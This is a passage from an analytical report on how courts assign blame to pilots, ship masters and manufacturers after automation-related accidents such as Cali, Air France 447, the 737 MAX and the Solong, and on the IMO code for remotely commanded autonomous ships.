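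American and its insurers paid about $300 million to victims and families, then sued two suppliers for a share. Jeppesen Sanderson had supplied the navigation data and Honeywell had made the computer. American's complaint, according to CBS News' *Jury*, was that Jeppesen had stored the beacon in a different computer file from most others. The suppliers replied that the pilots could have found it with the right entry. A federal jury in Miami divided the fault in 2000:

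| Company | Share of the fault |
|---|---|
| American Airlines | 75% |
| Jeppesen Sanderson | 17% |
| Honeywell | 8% |

If the court had applied these shares to the whole $300 million, the suppliers would have owed $75 million. FlightGlobal reported that further hearings would set the amount. American accepted that its crew's mistakes were the main cause but accused the suppliers of knowingly leaving the defect uncorrected for years.

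The 75% covers both the pilots' errors and the airline's own training and procedures, because the airline answered for both. The jury did not attribute the accident to pilot error or computer error alone. The way the data was stored made the wrong entry easy to make, but the crew should still have checked where the aircraft was turning.

#### Why the families needed to blame the pilots

The Warsaw Convention, an older treaty, applied to this flight. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, explained in another airline case that the convention and a later agreement among airlines capped damages at $75,000 for international flights to or from the United States. The cap did not apply to "willful misconduct", so a family that wanted more had to show that the pilots had done something much worse than make a mistake.

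In 1997 a judge ruled that the Cali crew had committed willful misconduct, and a jury then awarded one victim's family $565,000. CBS News' *Cali Crash Case Overturned* reported that the appeals court overturned the award because a jury should have decided whether the crew was at fault. But in the same ruling, *Piamba Cortes v. American*, the court agreed that Florida's law on dividing liability did not apply, so the airline could not use it to reduce what it owed the family by blaming its suppliers.

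The law has moved away from blaming the commander in one respect. The Montreal Convention removed the cap on liability for negligence, so passengers' lawyers now have much less reason to blame the captain.

### Air France flight 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Three pilots shared the flight, and the captain was resting when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured airspeed. He returned less than three minutes before the aircraft crashed.

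| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 02:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit, with the two co-pilots at the controls |
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects at 35,000 feet, the aircraft changes to alternate law, and the co-pilot flying pulls the nose up |
| 02:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again after 29 seconds, but the aircraft has climbed to about 37,000 feet and lost about 50 knots |
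| 02:10:50 | The other co-pilot starts calling the captain |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and the co-pilot flying adds thrust but keeps pulling up |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returns to find the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the Atlantic, killing everyone on board |

The stall warning had sounded for 54 seconds, but it stopped around when the captain came in. The measured speed had become so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The captain had full legal authority over the flight, but he had missed the start of the emergency and the aircraft was giving him misleading cues.

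The co-pilots also made serious errors. They did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, and neither recognised the stall. One called out that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague to descend, but the colleague did not correct the climb enough.

#### An acquittal and then a conviction

All three pilots died, so prosecutors could charge only those who had built the aircraft, run the airline or trained the crew. French law allows a company to stand trial for manslaughter. When a fault contributed only indirectly to a death, ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company, but an individual, such as a manager, must have committed a more serious fault. That higher standard would not have protected a surviving pilot whose handling had directly caused the deaths.

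In 2019, investigating judges dropped the case against Airbus and Air France over the Rio-Paris crash. An appeal court sent it to trial in 2021, and in April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. According to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), the judge, Sylvie Daunis, found that Airbus had been negligent in four ways and Air France in one, but saw no definite causal link between these failings and the crash. The court still held the companies liable under civil law, which requires less certainty.

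On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies. It fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), which is less than €1,000 for each person who died.

The court's statement of reasons, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), sets out four faults by Airbus. The company had underrated the danger of losing the speed readings, and a more serious classification would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded. It had been slow to warn airlines about earlier incidents and had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident. It had not programmed the cockpit's warning screen to explain the source of the malfunction in the first seconds. During the accident, one co-pilot had read out that screen's messages in no clear order.

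Air France had not trained its crews properly for this situation. It had also mishandled reports from its own pilots, who had had the same icing problem several times in 2008 and 2009.

The defence argued that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash, but the court found that the case file did not support this. According to experts, the crew could still have recovered from the stall at 35,000 feet, roughly the aircraft's altitude when the captain returned to the cockpit. The court reasoned that a crew with the right procedure would have reacted correctly.

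The two judgments differ largely over whether better-prepared pilots would have saved the aircraft. The appeal court was certain that they would have, while the trial court could not be. Bainbridge's point that skills fade without practice helps to explain the appeal court's view. But nobody can rerun the flight with the same crew and better training, so that court's certainty is open to question.

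*French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026), a news agency report in Arab News, quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This is stronger than the court's written list of faults, which says each one contributed "indirectly, but certainly" to the deaths, because a company's negligence can be a certain cause without being the only one.

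In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the convictions. Airbus (2026) objected that they contradicted the investigating judges' decision of 2019. Airbus and Air France both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

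The two MAX crashes also killed everyone in the cockpit, and American prosecutors turned to Boeing. In January 2021 they charged it with conspiracy to defraud the United States, not manslaughter. They alleged that two Boeing employees had misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down.

Boeing admitted responsibility and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors postpone prosecution while the company keeps certain promises. The settlement was worth $2.5 billion, according to Flying. The victims' families challenged it, and in 2022 the judge ruled that the people who died were crime victims with a right to consultation, because the fraud had directly harmed them.

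According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, prosecutors decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal in December. In May 2025 the two sides signed a new agreement not to prosecute, and on 6 November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the government's request.

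The judge, Reed O'Connor, wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the flying public's safety, but that he had no authority to reject it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The families appealed. Three Fifth Circuit judges denied their petitions in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), and in May the court refused to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). Boeing had agreed to pay $1.1 billion and make changes, but the case ended without a conviction.

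The appeal judges wrote that the crashes were caused by "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. The pilots were unfamiliar with the software because Boeing had left it out of their manual, so the phrase is not a criticism of them, though it could sound like one out of context.

#### The only employee on trial

Prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX. His job included giving the FAA the information it needed to decide how much training pilots required. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* summarises the indictment, which alleged that he learned of an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and hid it. The FAA then removed every mention of MCAS from the report that airlines used to train their pilots.

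In March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit Mark Forkner of four counts of wire fraud, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. One juror suggested to *Flying* magazine that the problem was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

Forkner's trial resembles the pattern Elish describes, in that prosecutors made a deal with the company and tried an employee. But he commanded neither flight, so the trial is not an example of a commander taking the blame. The jury acquitted him, and no Boeing manager senior to him was charged.

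Managers sometimes stand trial. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent manslaughter over the mid-air collision at Überlingen and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted were managers, who received suspended prison sentences.

Boeing did pay in the civil courts. In May 2026 a federal jury in Chicago awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old passenger on the Ethiopian flight. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family of 737 MAX* (2026) describes this as one of the last remaining cases from the two crashes. A civil claim by one family can therefore cost a manufacturer far more than the French criminal fine for 228 deaths.

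### The *Prestige*

Ship's masters are more likely than airline captains to survive an accident and face prosecutors. Apostolos Mangouras was the master of the *Prestige*, an ageing tanker carrying 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, when its hull cracked in a storm off north-west Spain on 13 November 2002. Spanish officials refused to let the ship shelter near the coast and had it towed out to sea. Six days later it broke in two and sank. Most of its oil spilled, and much of it washed up on Spanish and French beaches.

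Spain held Mangouras in custody for 83 days, until the ship's insurer paid bail of €3 million. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the amount was far beyond his means. In 2010 a majority of the judges upheld the amount, partly because of the scale of the pollution and the interests of those behind the ship.

In 2013 a court in Galicia acquitted Apostolos Mangouras, master of the oil tanker Prestige, of an environmental crime and convicted him only of disobeying the authorities, because he had delayed accepting a tow. It also acquitted the Spanish official who had helped decide to send the ship away. In January 2016 Spain's Supreme Court convicted Mangouras of recklessly damaging the environment and sentenced him to two years in prison. It held that he had taken an overloaded ship, which he knew to be in poor condition, on a winter voyage.

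Because the court found that he had been reckless, he also lost his protection under the Civil Liability Convention. The court held him liable for the damage, along with the owner and the insurer. Later rulings put the losses at well over €1 billion.

Mangouras is closer to being a scapegoat than most convicted commanders. He had not built or maintained the hull, and he did not choose to take a leaking ship into the Atlantic. SOLAS protected his decisions from the owner's interference, but it did not oblige Spain to open a port. However, the court blamed him for a decision he made before the emergency, which was to sail in an overloaded ship, and a master can refuse to do that. No automatic system caused the spill, so the case is evidence of how States treat masters but not of how courts treat commanders whose computers fail.

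### The *Solong*

The trial of Vladimir Motin, master of the container ship *Solong*, involved automation because he blamed a collision on his confusion over the steering controls. On 10 March 2025 he was alone on watch off England's east coast. At 09:47 the *Solong*, moving at 16 knots, hit the *Stena Immaculate*, an anchored tanker carrying more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The impact caused an immediate explosion. Mark Angelo Pernia, a 38-year-old sailor at the *Solong*'s bow, died.

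English prosecutors charged Motin with gross negligence manslaughter, which requires carelessness so serious that a jury considers it criminal. The Crown Prosecution Service said in *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over 'exceptionally bad' negligence* (2026) that he did nothing to prevent the crash. The jury convicted him in February 2026.

#### The wrong button

Motin said he had noticed the tanker from eight nautical miles away and watched it by eye from about three. He planned to turn at one mile. He said he then pressed a button to switch from autopilot to manual steering, but the ship did not respond. He did not see the small green light that showed the autopilot was on. The lit button had a sticker of a robot's head, which he said he mistook for a smiley face and took to mean manual steering. He said that by half a mile he believed he had no steering at all.

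The judge in *R v Vladimir Motin* (Baker, 2026) rejected this. The top button was for autopilot and the bottom one for manual steering. Another master had added the stickers because the original labels had worn away, and he had explained them to Motin in April 2024. Motin had since sailed with them for months without difficulty. After the collision, he said nothing to his crew about losing the steering.

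Baker thought it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout for about three-quarters of an hour and did not see the tanker until he hit it or was about to. The judge made this finding of probability to decide the sentence. Unusually, it was more lenient than Motin's own story, in which he knew about the tanker and sailed into it at full speed without stopping the engine or warning anyone. The judge said that sounding the general alarm would surely have saved Pernia.

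Baker sentenced Motin to six years in prison, noting that Motin had routinely sailed with the watch alarm off although he knew this broke SOLAS. The judge called him "a serious accident waiting to happen" but did not find that the alarm would have prevented this accident.

The court examined the controls, the labels and Motin's experience with them rather than assuming that a master is to blame for whatever his autopilot does. It had less help with the psychology, because the experts at the trial were master mariners, not specialists in human behaviour. Worn labels and home-made stickers are poor design, and the *Aratere*'s crew showed that experienced people can fail to take back the steering. But by his own account Motin had half an hour's warning, and he could have slowed the ship without touching the steering, so on the evidence at the trial he was not a moral crumple zone.

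The criminal case concerned Motin's conduct. It did not settle whether the company should have known that he sailed without the watch alarm, or what the wider cause of the accident was.

### Seafarers facing criminal charges

Criminal charges against masters may be fairly common, beyond well-known cases such as Mangouras and Motin. Seafarers' Rights International, a research centre in London, surveyed 3,480 seafarers of 68 nationalities in 2011 and 2012. About 8% of all respondents and nearly 24% of masters had faced criminal charges. Most of the seafarers who had been charged thought the authorities had treated them unfairly.

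The survey covers charges of every kind, including pollution and smuggling, and does not show how many people were guilty. Seafarers who had faced charges may also have been more willing to reply. The survey therefore cannot show that a quarter of all masters face charges, or that machines were to blame. The comparison between masters and other seafarers is more informative because both groups answered the same questions. A much larger share of masters reported charges, although they have usually spent more years at sea in which to be charged.

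A foreign master under arrest may not speak the local language or know a lawyer. In 2006, IMO and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for workers' rights, issued guidelines on treating seafarers fairly after a maritime accident. In March 2025, IMO's Legal Committee adopted further guidelines for seafarers detained by a foreign State on suspicion of a crime in the course of their work on board.

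The new guidelines advise port, coastal and flag States, seafarers' home countries, shipowners and seafarers. Marine Link's *IMO Finalizes Guidelines on Fair Treatment of Seafarers* (2024) described the draft's aims as fair treatment during an investigation and detention for no longer than necessary. The guidelines are not binding and do not cover how a court should divide the blame between a master and an autopilot. They could still improve the evidence, since a master with a lawyer and an interpreter can explain more accurately what was on the screens.

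### How often do commanders take the blame for a machine?

These cases can't be used to calculate how often each party is held responsible, because they are famous accidents and most ended in a trial or a large settlement. Many other claims settle privately, and a company that quietly dismisses a captain leaves no court record. A decision not to prosecute may also leave almost no public trace.

The contrast between aviation and shipping may also be misleading. French and American prosecutors pursued companies after crashes that killed all the pilots, while Spanish and English prosecutors had a surviving master to charge. If the captain of flight 447 had lived, France might have tried him alongside Airbus and Air France, and the companies could have blamed him in court.

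The role of automation also differed widely among these cases. In *Brouse* the automation worked and the pilot did not keep a lookout. The Solong's master blamed the automation but did not convince the judge. A defect in data, design or warnings contributed at Cali, on flight 447 and on the MAX, and in all three cases a supplier or manufacturer shared the blame, paid damages or both. These three cases are good evidence that courts do not always hold only the commander responsible, but they are not evidence of what happens after less prominent accidents, in which a pilot or master may not have a wealthy airline or hundreds of bereaved families pressing for a closer look at the equipment.

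A single verdict can be an unreliable guide to whom courts will hold responsible. French judges considered one crash four times between 2019 and 2026, and each decision after the first went against the one before.

A better study would start with accidents and serious incidents in which an automatic system contributed and the commander survived, whether or not anyone went to court. It would include Qantas flight 72, whose captain faced no charges. For each event, it would record what the commander knew, how much time there was and whether the controls responded, then compare this with any charge, lost licence or dismissal. If commanders with little control were penalised as often as those who could have prevented the accident, the critics would have strong evidence that the title mainly assigns blame.

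## Command of a ship from shore under the IMO code for autonomous ships

Mangouras and Motin were on board when their ships got into trouble, and both were soon in custody. In May 2026 the IMO adopted rules that allow the master of a cargo ship to work in an office ashore, possibly in another country, with nobody on the ship.

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the text of the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). IMO defines a MASS as a ship that can, to some degree, operate independently of human interaction. It invited governments to apply the Code voluntarily from 1 July 2026, and the Code's provisions use "should" where a treaty would use "shall". IMO hopes a binding version will enter into force on 1 January 2032.

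The Code covers cargo ships on which software, or staff at a remote operations centre, can do work that the crew on board would otherwise do. The centre is a site away from the ship where people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. The Code does not apply to passenger ships, warships or high-speed cargo craft, and an ordinary autopilot does not bring a ship under it. Because the Code supplements SOLAS, nobody may restrict a master's decisions on safety, wherever the master is.

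### Where the master may be

Under paragraph 14.2.1, the master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship "at all times", however it is run, and may be on board or at a remote operations centre. A voyage may have several masters, but only one should be responsible for the ship at a time.

The master should be physically on board if there are "crew or persons on board", so only a ship with no one on board can have a master ashore. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, sees the industry's attention moving from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society (a body that sets and checks technical standards for ships), and the article is an opinion piece without figures. If the forecast is right, most autonomous ships will carry at least a few people for some years, and their masters will stay on board. That would partly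 address the concern of the Nautical Institute, which published an argument by Captain Aly Elsayed for adequate crewing as a precaution.

Taken literally, the provision goes further than its drafters probably intended. A harbour pilot who boards an uncrewed ship to guide it into port would count as a person on board, as would a technician who comes out by launch to repair the radar.

Rescues are the hardest case. Chapter 21 of the Code keeps the master's duty under SOLAS to help people in distress. The ship's rescue equipment should work without a crew, and survivors should have safe accommodation and a way to talk to the remote operations centre. But as soon as the first survivor boards an uncrewed ship, it is carrying a person without a master on board. Chapter 21 is plainly written for survivors to deal with someone ashore, so a flag State will have to reconcile the two chapters. A draft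 from March 2025 had nearly the same sentence, so the wording was not a last-minute mistake.

Working hours raise another difficulty. A master asleep in the cabin is still on board, but a shore master who goes home is neither on board nor at a remote operations centre, so the company will presumably have to change masters at the end of each shift. With 12-hour shifts, a ten-day crossing would involve 19 changes of command.

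Each new master should have enough time to understand the situation and get to know the ship before taking responsibility. When the joint working group of three IMO committees discussed this in May 2024, IMO recorded a concern that frequent changes of master could make it hard for masters to exercise their authority. Ferries already change masters often, but a ferry master usually repeats a familiar crossing. On a long voyage, the master on duty on Thursday would rely on a route that someone else approved on Monday. If the ship ran aground, an investigator would have to work out which of them should have noticed the shoal.

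### What a shore master should be able to know and do

Paragraph 8.7.3, which is central to the Code's approach to command, calls for every ship to have a human master, "regardless of the mode of operation", with "the means to intervene when necessary". The Code's definition of an "agent" includes software responsible for performing or supervising control actions, but software cannot be the master. Each ship has its own commander, whereas individual flights do not under the American proposal for delivery drones.

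The master and the remote operators, who handle the ship's functions from the centre, need more than a button to intervene. Under the rest of section 8.7, operators should be able to understand the system's output, check its decisions and override it, with "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. They should also be prepared at all times to take over from the software "without risk to the outcome of the task".

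That last standard is very high. Bainbridge's work gives good reason to doubt that people can meet it after hours of watching a ship that needs no help. The chapter on watchkeeping recommends designing the work to keep operators attentive, but gives no method.

#### Alerts

Under paragraph 13.3, the master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times. A shore master would therefore have the early warning that the *Manawanui*'s commanding officer, who was in her cabin, did not get.

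Only the operator in charge of a task should acknowledge or silence its alerts, although other workstations may display them. This keeps two people from answering the same alarm, or each from leaving it to the other. Designers should also keep the number of alerts low and, where practicable, allow no more than one for each situation. A master who receives alerts from several ships would have even more reason than a bridge officer to turn them off.

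#### The route

Under section 16.4.1, an autonomous navigation system should be unable to use a voyage plan, or any change to it, until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. This rule is aimed at accidents such as those of the *Ovit* and the *Muros*, whose masters had not checked routes that led over shoals. It cannot ensure that the master checks the plan carefully, since a person can approve a route with one click, but it would leave a record that someone approved it.

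During the voyage the system may leave the planned track within limits set beforehand, and should alert the master if conditions call for a larger departure. The code does not specify whether a big turn to avoid another ship counts as a change to the plan. If it did, the ship would have to wait for human approval while the other vessel came closer. The more sensible reading is that such turns fall under the provisions on avoiding collisions, which call for timely action and do not mention approval.

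#### The override

Under section 16.5, the means of overriding the navigation system should be simple to operate, independent of that system and able to give control immediately. The *Aratere*'s takeover button probably would not have met this standard, because the crew had to hold it for five seconds.

The override is tied to any place from which someone can control the ship's navigation, rather than to the master personally. It is in Part III of the Code, and a flag State may agree to waive chapters of that part for a particular ship. Part II, which always applies, contains the general requirement that the master have the means to intervene. A flag State could therefore relax the design standard for the override but should not approve a ship whose master has no way to intervene.

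Independence is harder to achieve ashore than on a bridge, because a separate switch on the master's desk is of little use if its signal shares a satellite link with everything else.

#### Overriding authority

The IMO code mentions the master's overriding authority in only one line. Paragraph 11.2.3 lists "maintenance of the principle of the overriding authority of the master" as one of six things to consider when a company writes its safety procedures, along with the layout of controls and the stress on staff. The line adds little to the master's authority, but it doesn't reduce it either, because the ISM Code and SOLAS still apply.

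The Code could usefully have added to the master's protection, because a master ashore may need more of it than a master at sea. A master in mid-ocean can ignore a phone call, but one at a remote operations centre may work down the corridor from the manager who wants the ship to arrive on time. The Code also lets a separate remote operation management company run the centre under its own safety system, so the master might work for a contractor that depends on the shipowner's business. The SOLAS ban on interfering with the master's decisions covers contractors too, but it does not help a master whose employer quietly loses the contract.

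### One master for several ships

The economic case for remote command depends partly on how many ships one master can command at once. A company that replaces each master at sea with several working shifts ashore may save little on masters' wages unless each commands more than one ship.

In April 2023, IMO's joint working group "supported the view in principle" that a master could be responsible for several autonomous ships at the same time, according to *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session*. The group also agreed that several masters could share one voyage, and it left the committees to settle the conditions for both arrangements. The Maritime Safety Committee concurred later that year.

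Two years later nobody had worked out the conditions. In a draft submission of March 2025, Germany pointed out that the subject had not been discussed in detail and that the draft Code had no provisions on it. Germany and its co-sponsors, including the shipmasters' federation IFSMA, proposed leaving the question to the experience-building phase, a period after adoption in which governments collect evidence on how the Code works.

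The adopted text limits each ship to one master at a time but sets no limit on the number of ships per master, either in the chapters or in the annexes. A few provisions come close:

- A centre that operates several ships needs a separate minimum safe manning document for each, and a plan for sharing out watchkeeping and other tasks. Every flag State that issued one of those documents must approve the plan (paragraph 5.9.4).
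- If a centre whose operators have approval to control one ship takes on a second, the flag State may need to review the assumptions behind the approval (paragraph 6.4.2).
- Workstations that show alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and be able to pass one ship's alerts to another workstation (paragraph 13.4.2).
- The summary of who does what, which the flag State approves, should make it possible to evaluate the operators' expected workload (annex 1, paragraph 2.4).
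- The form for a centre's official record has a space for its operational limitations, with the number of control stations as one example.

A flag State could use these provisions to set a limit for a particular centre. If a centre serves ships of several flags, the strictest flag State could set the limit for all of them by refusing to approve the shared plan. But none of the provisions requires a government to choose a number. Most of them concern the workload of operators, and they cover the master's workload only indirectly.

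#### Delegating tasks

A master with several ships has to rely on other people. The joint working group's 2024 principle that a master may delegate tasks but not authority is less clear in practice than it sounds. Another IMO group took up delegation again in the autumn of 2025. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee decided that delegation needed no separate provisions "at this stage", according to IMO.

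An operator who turns a ship to avoid a fishing boat is clearly performing a task under the master's authority, just as an officer on watch does. But if a master with five ships tells the operators to decide for themselves whether to turn back in bad weather, and to report in the morning, the master has arguably given them the authority while keeping the title. Night orders on a conventional ship raise the same problem in a milder form, because an officer in doubt can have the master on the bridge within a minute or two, while an operator ashore may find the master busy with another ship.

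### A lost link in traffic

Suppose a shore master is responsible for three uncrewed ships, A, B and C, each with a remote operator at a workstation. The flag State has approved the arrangement. At two in the morning, ship B is moving through a busy strait at 12 knots, and a ferry is due to cross ahead of it. Ship B then loses its connection to the remote operations centre.

The ship should then enter a fallback state, a condition planned in advance for when it can no longer stay within its approved operating limits. It might slow down, hold its position, anchor, or continue while avoiding other traffic.

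| Time | What the master knows about ship B | What the master can do | What the master answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before departure | The route, the areas of weak coverage and the planned fallback states | Reject or change the voyage plan | Approving a route on which the fallback states would be dangerous |
| 02:00, the link fails | The last position, course and traffic picture, and that the link is down | Try a backup link, call the coastguard and ask it to warn nearby ships | Noticing the failure and giving the warning promptly |
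| 02:01, the ship enters a fallback state | Which state it should have entered, perhaps without confirmation | Follow the ship's broadcast position through the coastguard | The ship's safe operation, as at all times |
| 02:06, the ferry crosses | Whatever the coastguard or the ferry reports | Nothing on board ship B | The same, although the software decides |
| 02:10, ship A reports an engine fault | No more than before | Hand ship A to another master, or deal with both ships | How the master divides attention, and whether a handover was safe |
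| 02:20, the link returns | A new traffic picture, which takes time to understand | Take control, or leave the ship in its fallback state | Taking over too early or too late |

At 12 knots a ship covers about 370 metres a minute. If ship B has not slowed down, it is more than two kilometres from its last known position by the time the ferry crosses. The master of the *Marco Polo* had to learn his true position from a rescue centre. This master would similarly depend on the coastguard, but could not look out from the ship's bridge.

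Under the Code, the connection should survive any single failure, so a complete loss means that at least two failures have occurred or that one fault has disabled both the main link and its backup. The ship should also be able to notify the remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but if the lost link caused the fallback, the message may not reach them. The master can then only assume that the software has done what the approved documents describe.

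#### Who chose what the ship does?

Stopping may be a safe fallback state in open water but a dangerous one in a traffic lane, where the ship behind expects ship B to keep moving. Chapter 8 of the Code allows for this by recommending more than one fallback state where the risks call for it, and none of them should create an "intolerable risk". But engineers design these states and a flag State approves them, probably long before the master on duty has any involvement with the ship. Most of the important decisions therefore come before the emergency, as with a delivery drone that loses its radio link.

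The master has no direct means to intervene between 02:00 and 02:20, although paragraph 8.7.3 calls for them. The programmed fallback can be treated as part of the master's means of intervention, since the master approved the voyage knowing what the ship would do. This is more practical than saying that every outage puts the ship outside the Code. Under this reading, the master's final authority over ship B during the outage consists only of the earlier decision to let it sail.

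In the 2024 discussions, some delegates suggested that a qualified person on board could take on the master's tasks until the connection to shore was restored. This would not work on a ship with no one aboard, and if a ship does carry people, the master should now be aboard anyway.

#### The other two ships

Under paragraph 13.4.3, when an emergency alarm goes off, "dedicated human operators, including the master", should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. A master who gives one ship that much attention cannot also command others properly.

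The master could hand ships A and C to a colleague, but the new master should have time to understand each ship's situation before taking responsibility, and ship A already has an engine fault. The centre would need a spare master who is awake, qualified and following those ships before anything goes wrong. The number of masters in reserve may therefore matter more than a fixed cap on ships per master. For example, a centre with ten ships, two masters and a third in reserve could be safer than one with three ships and a single master.

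#### If ship B hits the ferry

A court that followed the *Solong* judge's approach would ask what the master could have done and when. Calling the coastguard was the only means available, so a master who waited a quarter of an hour to call would be easier to blame than one who called within two minutes. A master would also be easier to blame for having approved a route through the strait knowing that the ship's only fallback was to stop.

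The evidence would be better than in most cases at sea. The ship and the centre should keep enough data to reconstruct the whole operation, including the software's decisions, and give it to investigators on request. Prosecutors could see what was on the master's screen and for how long.

The Code does not settle who pays for damage. During the May 2026 session, one State wanted the preamble to stress liability, including possible strict liability for highly autonomous ships, which would require someone to pay without proof of fault. The adopted preamble does not mention liability. Because the master is responsible "at all times", that responsibility continues through an outage in which the master can do almost nothing, and no provision makes the company or the designer responsible for the choice of fallback state. A prosecutor who relied only on paragraph 14.2.1 could make a shore master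 what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over. But the Code also requires the company to plan for a lost connection and makes the software maker accountable for its product.

### How often do people have to step in?

The number of ships a master can safely command depends on how often each one needs help. Japan has tested autonomous ships under MEGURI 2040, a programme launched in 2020 by the Nippon Foundation, a charity. In early 2022 the container ship *Suzaku* made a round trip of about 790 kilometres between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay, through some of the world's busiest waters. It had a crew on board, and staff at a centre near Tokyo monitored it. The companies involved reported that the ship navigated itself for about 99% of the 40-hour voyage.

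This was impressive, but the percentage is a poor measure of a shore master's workload. One per cent of 40 hours is 24 minutes. A master could plan for a single 24-minute stretch in a difficult channel, but not for 24 separate minutes at unpredictable times. The crew on board could also step in without relying on a satellite link, so the figure is much better evidence of how well the software steered than of how well somebody ashore could have replaced the crew. The second stage of the programme, with four vessels and two remote operations centres, is closer to the arrangement in the Code.

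Norway's *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship built to run without a crew, began carrying containers from a fertiliser plant to a nearby port in 2022 with people on board. The owner planned to remove them after about two years of testing, but they were still there when the two years ended. The route is short and sheltered, which should make the ship one of the easier ones to run from shore. The delay suggests that removing the last few people is harder than automating most of the steering, though it does not prove that the technology failed, since regulators also had to be satisfied.

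Small differences in workload can change how often two or more ships need the same master at once. Suppose each ship needs its master's full attention 1% of the time, at random moments. A master with three ships would face overlapping demands for about 2.6 hours a year. With ten ships, the overlap would rise to about 37 hours, because the number of possible pairs of ships rises from 3 to 45. If each ship needed attention 5% of the time, even three ships would produce about 64 hours of overlap.

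The true figures would probably be worse, because emergencies do not occur at random. A storm, a satellite failure or a cyberattack can affect several ships at once. The Code addresses this danger by classing any abnormal condition that affects more than one ship as an alarm. A calculation like this is not a sound basis for limiting the number of ships per master, but a flag State could use the same method with real data from a centre's first year.

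### Does the law of the sea allow a master ashore?

The IMO code is voluntary, so it cannot change a treaty, and its preamble requires autonomous ships to conform to UNCLOS. Article 94 of that convention requires every ship to have a qualified master but does not specify where the master must be.

Supporters of remote command can also cite the rest of the same sentence, which requires the crew to be appropriate "in qualification and numbers" for the ship's type, size, machinery and equipment. For a ship whose equipment does all the work on board, the appropriate number could be zero.

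Opponents reply that nobody who negotiated the convention in the 1970s and early 1980s had such a ship in mind. At the 2024 meeting, one delegation argued that the master's overriding authority, as the ISM Code describes it, implies a master on board. But it accepted that a master might sometimes be at a remote operations centre if governments set clear conditions for transferring responsibility. Its objection was therefore more about safeguards than about whether a master can legally be ashore.

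The wording of UNCLOS favours the supporters, but the STCW Convention, the treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, is harder to reconcile with their position. It requires the officer on watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom. Paragraph 14.1.3 of the MASS Code lets a flag State treat a remote operations centre as such a location, even though a chartroom is a few steps from the bridge and the centre may be on another continent. One delegation objected in May 2026 that there was too little experience to justify this, but the working group kept the paragraph. A binding Code would have a stronger legal basis if governments amended the watchkeeping rules themselves.

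#### A ship in one country and its master in another

UNCLOS also requires the flag State to exercise jurisdiction over the master, officers and crew in matters concerning the ship. This is harder when the master is ashore than when everyone is on board, because a ship could fly the flag of one country while its master works in a second and an accident happens in a third. In 2024, some delegations worried about how a flag State would inspect a remote operations centre on foreign soil, and one argued that a centre, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag State's territory.

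IMO's Legal Committee had already found no specific legal obstacle to regulating the centres on the model of the ISM Code, but noted that the flag State and the host State would need an agreement for effective oversight. The joint working group saw no need to go further. That was reasonable for a voluntary code, but a flag State that approves a foreign centre without such an agreement may be unable to send inspectors there.

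Prosecutors would have a similar difficulty. Spain could hold Mangouras for 83 days because he was in Spain. If an uncrewed ship commanded from another country spilled oil on the same coast, Spain could detain the ship but would have to ask that country's government to hand over the master. That might protect some masters from unfair detention. It might also lead prosecutors to pursue the company, which is easier to find and has more to lose.

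#### Can a coastal State keep such ships out?

At the May 2026 session, one State reserved the right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. A State can refuse such ships entry to its ports, but under article 21 of UNCLOS it cannot impose its own manning rules on foreign ships that are only passing through its territorial sea, unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international standards.

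The coastal State could invoke that exception by arguing that the accepted standards are SOLAS and STCW, which assume a crew on board. The flag State could invoke it too, replying that IMO has now adopted a code for ships without a crew. While the Code remains voluntary, the coastal State probably has the better argument, and a shipowner planning an uncrewed voyage along several coasts would be wise to ask those coastal States for permission first.

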